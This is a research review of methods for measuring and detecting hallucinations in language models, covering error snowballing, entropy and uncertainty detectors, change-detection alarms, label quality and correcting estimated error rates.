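Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this decline gets worse in bigger models. The study used long factual answers from three families of open models, with reasoning turned off, and had Claude check each claim by searching the web. A statistical model then estimated the hallucination rate, here the share of claims that are unsupported, at the start and end of an answer. Chakrabarti reports the relative rise. The last two columns convert it into ordinary rates for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, an expanded version of LongFact:

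| Model | Rate at start | Relative rise | Rate at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The paper's title is misleading, because the largest model is the most accurate at both the start and the end of an answer. Even at the end, Qwen3-32B errs less than half as often as Qwen3-0.6B does at the start. Measuring the relative rise in errors also makes models that start badly look better, because an error rate of 63% can't rise by more than 59% of itself. In percentage points, accuracy falls most for the 4B model. The table supports the conclusions that scale improves the start of an answer more than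 the rest, and that checking only the first few claims would overrate a large model.

Chakrabarti also calculated the relative risk of an error after an error. To reduce the effect of topics that a model knows nothing about, these figures cover only answers with both supported and unsupported claims:

| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
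|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the gap between the two error rates stays at about 20 percentage points, but the relative risk keeps rising because errors after supported claims become rarer.

Errors cluster in these answers, but clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. An answer about an architect may cover a famous building in one paragraph and the architect's obscure childhood in another, and errors would gather in the second paragraph even if no error caused another. The program that splits the text into claims can also add to the clustering, since it may turn one false sentence into two false claims in a row.

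This problem is much worse for tokens. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages, Itkin found that the chance of a hallucinated token was 0.004 after a faithful token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one. These figures mostly reflect the length of the marked passages, which average 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, so they aren't a good measure of snowballing.

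### Bias and risk

Chakrabarti explains the decline with a formula that compares a model with a larger one, which the paper calls an "oracle". For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p(x) in the model − ln p(x) in the larger model

The average squared disagreement, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, then splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

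Chakrabarti calls the average of δ the bias and its variance the risk. Suppose the larger model is surer than the smaller one that Canberra is the capital of Australia:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Larger model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disagreement δ | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |

The bias is 0.6 × (−0.29) + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.16, and its square is about 0.02. Subtracting that from the average of δ², which is about 0.41, gives a risk of about 0.39. The two models differ fairly little on average, but the difference depends heavily on which token the smaller one draws. According to Chakrabarti, drawing "Sydney" turns that risk into bias, because the wrong city is then in the context of everything that follows.

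In tests on biographies, risk made up 31% of the squared disagreement in the 1.7B model and 49% in the 14B model. Both risk and bias shrank as model size increased, but bias shrank faster.

The larger model is an odd choice of oracle, because the formula measures disagreement with it and so misses errors that the two models share. In most of the work on Qwen, the oracle was Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, and both make plenty of mistakes on the same questions. If the oracle and the model being tested both gave Sydney a probability of 0.98 and agreed on everything else, δ would be zero for every token, and so would bias and risk. Chakrabarti repeated one analysis with DeepSeek-V3, which is from a different family, and got a broadly similar pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 could also share errors with the model being tested.

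The paper also argues that a model can't detect its own risk. A model's entropy appears in the formula for bias,

bias = the larger model's average surprise at the model's tokens − the model's entropy

but not in the formula for risk. This is correct algebra, but it doesn't show that risk is undetectable. A quantity can be missing from a formula and still be correlated with the result, and Chakrabarti found that entropy and risk jump together at the onset. Hidden states might also contain information about risk that the next-token distribution doesn't.

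The strongest evidence comes from Chakrabarti, who intervened whenever the disagreement passed a threshold. The intervention lowered the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed, mostly by reducing the probability of tokens with unusually large disagreement. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% (13 to 33 percentage points) across six models. Unlike Cherukuri and Varshney's test of basins, this test counted false claims in the altered text.

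But the method uses the larger model at every step, so the smaller one benefits from the larger one's greater knowledge. The figures also come from the best-performing setting for each model. The experiment shows that well-timed help can prevent later errors, but a developer who could run the larger model throughout might prefer to use it to write the answer.

### Uncertainty at the onset and after it

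The first wrong token is easier to detect than the ones that follow. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this on RAGTruth answers from four older open models. Token entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from faithful tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level. This makes sense because once a model has written "Bennelong", the word "Point" is easy to predict whether or not the building being described stands there.

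Entropy may partly be detecting where a fact begins. In "The roof is made of copper", several materials could follow "of", so entropy would be high there even if the roof really were copper. Yeom and colleagues found that entropy in full-sentence answers peaked at the commitment step whether the answer was correct or hallucinated, and the two groups overlapped considerably. Snel and Oh compared the first wrong token with faithful tokens in general, many of which are predictable grammar. Comparing it with the first tokens of correct names and dates would be a fairer test. Snel and Oh also found that how easily the first wrong token could be detected varied heavily from one answer to the next.

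Entropy rises at the start of a hallucination even when it is measured with a different model from the one that generated the text. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of 1,136 hallucinated passages. This entropy was calculated by running the finished text through TinyLlama, a small model, so it measures how hard the next word was for TinyLlama to predict, not how uncertain the generating model was. Chakrabarti measured the generating model's own entropy and found a larger rise, from 0.57 to 1.39 in Qwen3-8B, but used different questions and a different way of marking errors.

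That rise disappears quickly. In the four Qwen3 models that Chakrabarti tested, the extra entropy halved in less than one token, the extra bias in about three, and the extra risk, measured as a standard deviation, in three to five. In Qwen3-8B, where the extra risk had a half-life of 4.4 tokens, about four fifths of it was gone after ten tokens, which may be less than a sentence. The rise is therefore unlikely to explain by itself why errors are more common several paragraphs later. However, the wrong statement stays in the context and could still affect what the model writes.

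Semantic entropy also weakens after the onset. Chakrabarti compared its average value for the unsupported claim that begins a run of errors with its value for the unsupported claims that immediately follow:

| Model | First error in a run | Later errors in the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
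| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The later errors were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858), so a detector with a fixed threshold could catch the start of a run of errors and miss most of the rest. *Pigeonholing* found that models become more confident after seeing a wrong answer, which may explain why the detector would miss them.

But these averages cover only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy falls just as much for supported claims later in an answer, a lower threshold there could still separate supported from unsupported claims equally well. Chakrabarti doesn't report an AUROC for each position and leaves a direct comparison of detectors to future work. No person reviewed a sample of Claude's verdicts, so the labels need checking too.

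### Raising an alarm during generation

A detector that works while the model is writing has to react soon after the onset without interrupting correct answers. Itkin treats this as a problem of quickest change detection, a field that grew out of factory inspection. The classic method, called CUSUM, keeps a running score:

score = max(0, previous score + evidence from the new token)

A token's evidence is positive if the token looks more like hallucinated text than faithful text, and negative otherwise. The score is a running total of the evidence that can't fall below 0. Suppose four tokens give evidence of −1, −1, 2 and 2, and the alarm goes off at a score of 3. The score after each token is 0, 0, 2 and 4, so the alarm goes off at the fourth token. If the hallucination began at the third token, the delay is one token.

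Theory also gives an approximate lower limit on the average delay:

shortest delay ≈ ln(average number of tokens between false alarms) / average evidence per hallucinated token

Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens and estimated that each hallucinated token provides 3.5 nats of evidence. Dividing ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, by 3.5 gives a detection delay of about 1.3 tokens. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each token as independent evidence, while neighbouring tokens tend to repeat the same information.

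Real detectors were much slower. The quickest, which used small neural networks to process the answer in order, flagged the onsets they caught 11 to 13 tokens late, but they caught only 24% to 30% of them. A detector that scored each token separately caught 40%, with a delay of about 18 tokens. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

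Even this performance depends on allowing many false alarms. Answers in the collection average about 120 tokens, so a rate of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens means about one false alarm per answer that contains no hallucination.

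## Whether internal scores can replace a count of errors

Measures of uncertainty, instability and onset score an answer from the model's own probabilities, repeated answers or hidden states, without looking anything up. If these internal scores were good enough, researchers might no longer need to check claims against a reference, which is slow and prone to mistakes of its own. Someone who wants to replace counts with internal scores has to defend three premises:

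1. A count of unsupported claims misses something important about a model's errors.
2. Internal scores measure what the count misses.
3. Researchers can confirm that the scores work without counting errors.

The third premise is crucial, because without it someone still has to count errors to find out what the scores mean.

### Errors that a single rate mixes together

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put factual questions to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They repeated each question with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five decoding settings, and sorted the questions that the model first got wrong into three groups:

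- Recoverable errors: at least one variation produced the right answer.
- Persistent errors: every variation produced a wrong answer, with no sign of doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variation produced the right answer, but at least one produced a hedged answer or "I don't know".

The paper calls persistent errors "confabulations" and recoverable ones "semantic illusions". This conflicts with the 2024 definition of confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal worked on both papers. If a model sometimes names the right drug target and sometimes a wrong one, its error is a confabulation under the 2024 definition but a semantic illusion in this paper.

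A single extra instruction changed the mix considerably:

| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One also allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The groups also respond differently to correction. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

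The first premise therefore holds for a single error rate. But Kim and colleagues found these groups by grading every answer as right or wrong, so a more detailed count can supply the information missing from a single rate. They recommend reporting the groups separately. Of 24 hallucination researchers they surveyed, 23 thought research should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

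### Agreement and truth

Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on the same questions. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of persistent errors, 36% of recoverable ones and 31% of cases where the model expressed uncertainty. The 50% is imprecise because few persistent errors remained and the detectors varied widely. Detectors that use hidden states did best on persistent errors, and those that rely on doubt expressed in the text did worst.

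The researchers don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, and they conclude that these methods mostly measure it. This conclusion is too harsh because they ran the detectors only on the original question, but put a question in the uncertainty group if the model expressed doubt under any variation of it. A detector could therefore have scored a wrong guess that expressed no doubt, and a high score would then be correct.

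In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that most uncertainty methods measure agreement rather than truth. They compare these methods to clustering, which sorts data into groups by similarity without knowing which group is right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly by grouping answers by meaning. Other methods link similar answers in a network and use its structure to estimate how many separate meanings there are.

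The comparison to clustering is weaker for methods that ask the model whether its own answer is true. Chen and colleagues call these methods clustering too, because answers with high and low scores separate in a plot of the model's hidden states, but a perfect detector of truth could produce the same plot. They exclude token probabilities, groups of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness from their claim.

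They also show that the methods disagree about which answers are uncertain, so the methods can't all be measuring the same thing. For a set of school science questions, they compared the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. If there were 1,000 questions, each method's list would contain 100 answers. The lists from semantic entropy and the model's own judgement would share about 15 answers, compared with about 10 for two random lists.

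Chen and colleagues answer several objections. One is that uncertainty scores should measure a model's own confidence, so a score that shows high confidence in a learned falsehood is working properly. They accept that such a score is useful for research, but reply that it is no safeguard, and that researchers already grade these methods on whether they find wrong answers. Another is that the high AUROCs make agreement a good enough stand-in for truth. They reply that easy cases dominate the AUROC, while confident errors do the most damage. These are good reasons not to treat agreement as proof, but it is still useful evidence, since an AUROC of 0.79 is far better than guessing.

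Their main proposals all require knowing which answers are right. For example, they want researchers to report how many errors a detector catches when it is limited to wrongly flagging fewer than one in a thousand correct answers.

### Detectors graded by counts

Researchers have tested nearly every detector so far by computing its AUROC from answers or claims that a person or program has marked as right or wrong. GPT-4 did the marking for semantic entropy, Claude for the probes that flag invented names, and people for RAGTruth. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes without reference answers but still needed marked answers to show that the probes found errors.

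If the marks are poor, so is the AUROC. Janiak and colleagues demonstrate this in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which grades the same detectors with two sets of labels. Many earlier studies used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in the reference, and counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3. Janiak and colleagues compared this with the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-4o mini. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions:

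| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models with word-overlap labels but loses on both with the judge's labels. Effective rank falls even further behind, so the near-tie that Wang and colleagues found between effective rank and semantic entropy may have depended on their word-overlap labels. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on one set of questions, but this divides the fall by the new score. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 31% of the original score.

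Answer length explains much of the difference. Word overlap penalises long answers, and no answer over 100 tokens reached the 0.3 threshold, however accurate it was. EigenScore also rises with length (the correlation is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it agrees with the labels partly because both depend on length. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

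Janiak and colleagues then used answer length as a detector. When the prompt included five examples and the judge supplied the labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, against 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. On Llama, length scored below both, at 0.721 against 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.747 for EigenScore. A new detector should at least beat this length baseline.

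The judge is also imperfect. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the judge and word overlap disagreed. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts and 40% of those from word overlap. Both figures would probably be higher in a random sample.

The design of a benchmark can also inflate scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six collections, four of which put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of those four, a control that compared only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe reached 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. On HaluBench, a collection of freely written answers, two probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.91, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54.

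The paper's details need some caution, because its text puts every detector between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The broader and more useful result is that the probes that did well had learned from answers someone had already marked, so they depended on error counts for both training and testing.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same dependence. It proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from samples of it, a classic problem that is hard in general. Adding labelled errors makes detection achievable. The proof concerns whether a detector can eventually decide if a model hallucinates at all, so it doesn't rule out a useful but imperfect score.

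### From flags to an error rate

Even a well-tested detector doesn't directly give an error rate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and a detector catches 80% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |

The detector flags 23% of the claims as unsupported, although only 5% are, and only 40 of its 230 flags (17%) are correct. Its AUROC is 0.80, about the same as the average for semantic entropy, so it isn't an unusually bad detector.

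The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same detector would flag 400 of them and 100 supported claims, so 80% of its flags would be correct. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found the same effect outside language modelling when they ran one detector on three pools of candidates. False items made up 81.7%, 9.0% and 0.0% of what it accepted.

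If the detector's own error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models, but it works for any detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the formula gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05, which is correct. But suppose the false alarm rate rises to 25% and nobody notices. The detector then flags about 278 claims, and the formula gives (0.278 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 13%. The estimated error rate has more than doubled, although the model's answers haven't changed.

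People have to label some claims to measure the detector's error rates. Suppose they label 200 at random, and find 10 unsupported claims and the same detection and false alarm rates as before. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected estimate of 5% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Simply counting the unsupported claims among the 200, without the detector, would give a margin of about 3 points. A better detector could reverse this comparison, and Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which a judge model improves on human labels alone.

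Comparing two models is even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that mistakes in the assumed error rates distort the estimate more when the detection rate and false alarm rate are closer together. In the example, the unnoticed change adds about 8 points to the estimate because the two rates are 60 points apart, and it would add about 16 if they were 30 points apart. Fiedler also tested judge models on answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers, and using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was ahead.

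The same arithmetic applies to the automatic judges that count unsupported claims in most benchmarks. But these judges have an advantage over probes, whose scores come with no explanation. A judge compares a claim with evidence, so a person can read the same evidence and find out why a verdict was wrong.

### Transfer to another language

A detector's false alarm rate could change with the subject, the model or the language. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes on Hindi or English answers from three open models and tested them on Hinglish, the mixture of the two languages that many people type. Their AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.991 and was usually within 0.05 of the AUROC of a probe trained on Hinglish. Probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in every comparison.

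This is much better than the transfer between different tasks that Orgad and colleagues found, but the test was easier than real Hinglish because Singh made it by swapping some Hindi words for English ones from a dictionary. The labels are a bigger problem, because they again came from word overlap with a reference answer. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, compared with 61% of its English ones. A correct answer in English would share almost no words with a Hindi reference, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the language or form of an answer.

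A high AUROC also doesn't show that the same threshold works in both languages. If every claim scored higher in Hinglish, false alarms would rise but the AUROC would stay the same. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), for example, used a trained detector to estimate hallucination rates in 30 languages and found no apparent link between a language's rate and the size of its digital footprint. Differences in the detector's false alarm rate could hide such a link, or create one, unless researchers measure and correct for them in each language.

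### Ordinary sampling variation

Scores based on repeated answers also need a baseline for how much a model's output varies anyway. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and sorted the results into groups of similar texts. Two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, purely because of sampling. When Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens designed to redirect a run, it ended in a different group from the matching undisturbed run about 67% of the time. The insertion therefore accounts for only about 32 percentage points of that 67%.

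Kaplanski recommends subtracting this baseline before treating disagreement as a sign of hallucination. This makes sense for tests that change something, such as the wording of a question, while sampling is on. It makes less sense for semantic entropy, where the variation from sampling is the signal. Subtracting the same number from every score also wouldn't change the AUROC. The 35% isn't a baseline for short factual answers, because it comes from long loops, in which small differences can grow, and Kaplanski didn't grade any text for accuracy.

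### Access and cost

Anyone can count the unsupported claims in a chatbot's answers, but reading its hidden states requires access to the network. Partly for this reason, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only open models. A public ranking based on probes of hidden states would need the cooperation of every company whose model is closed. Each model would also need its own probe, so differences in scores could come from the probes rather than the models.

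Speed is a stronger argument for internal scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that their two best probes take about 0.1 and 1.2 seconds per answer once hidden states are available, while SelfCheckGPT has to run the model ten more times. The students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours for about 120 claims.

Newer methods need fewer sampled answers. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) turns a model's different answers into a multiple-choice question and uses the probability of each option as its confidence. It was competitive using as few as two additional samples. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) needs only one answer. It groups tokens with similar meanings in advance and adds up their probabilities at each step, which could help when a model divides its probability between "Saint" and "St". Both methods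 reduce the computation needed to run a detector, but testing whether it works still requires labels.

### Warnings and causes

A system could use an internal score to detect a likely error before or during an answer, then search for a source or abstain, whereas a count comes too late to keep the reader from seeing the error. Singh's probes had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.953 on Hinglish even when they used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, though the doubts about the labels apply here too. False alarms matter less here than in estimating a rate, because an unnecessary search takes only extra time and money.

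*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a probe to find hallucinations so that the model can correct or retract them. The evaluation measures how often real errors get fixed and how often wrongly flagged text is left unchanged. Both figures depend on labels that separate real errors from false alarms.

Internal scores can also help identify the cause of an error, since token probabilities distinguish a wrong answer sampled by chance from one the model gave high probability. Kim and colleagues separated persistent from recoverable errors using outputs alone, but needed about ten rewordings of each question to get stable labels. A probe trained on those labels might make the same distinction from a single answer, which would help users decide whether to rephrase the question or look for a source.
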